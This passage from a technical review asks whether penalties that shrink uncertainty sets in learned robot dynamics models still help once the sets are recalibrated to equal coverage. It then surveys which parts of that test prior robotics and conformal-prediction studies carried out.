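Before recalibration, both penalties halve the set and raise the share of feasible gaps from 50% to 75%. Penalty A made the model overconfident without reducing its prediction errors, so recalibration doubles the set back to its original size and the robot gains nothing. Penalty B also made the model overconfident, but it reduced the errors by 30%, and the part of the gain that comes from smaller errors remains after recalibration.

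### Which parts of the test researchers have carried out

Lew and colleagues compared models with and without their penalty on task performance, but did not report set size or coverage for either. Shen and Chou compared set sizes, prediction errors and some task results, and used the true dynamics as a reference for size. Neither group recalibrated its models to equal coverage before comparing them or reported results for a range of penalty weights.

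The conformal studies are stronger on equal coverage. Yeh and colleagues gave all their methods the same coverage target, and Marques and Berenson did the same for global and local calibration. Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring $R_\lambda$, because they computed safety margins from held-out errors for both of their training methods and found smaller margins with joint training. But none of these groups tested a penalty on set size. Seo and Bajcsy varied the size of a calibrated set and compared the results with the true unsafe states, but they used the same world model throughout.

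Zhang and colleagues tested altered dynamics most thoroughly, with 20 values for each of seven physical properties, but did not state the coverage of their ensembles. Ma and colleagues compared several penalty weights, though their penalty acted on the planner's costs. Chen and colleagues varied caution by changing the multiplier of a trained network, which shows the trade-off for that network but not the effect of a training penalty.

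None of these studies compared models with and without a penalty on set size at equal coverage. Lew and colleagues' spacecraft simulation would be a good place to start, because it can generate any number of new payloads and its true dynamics are known.
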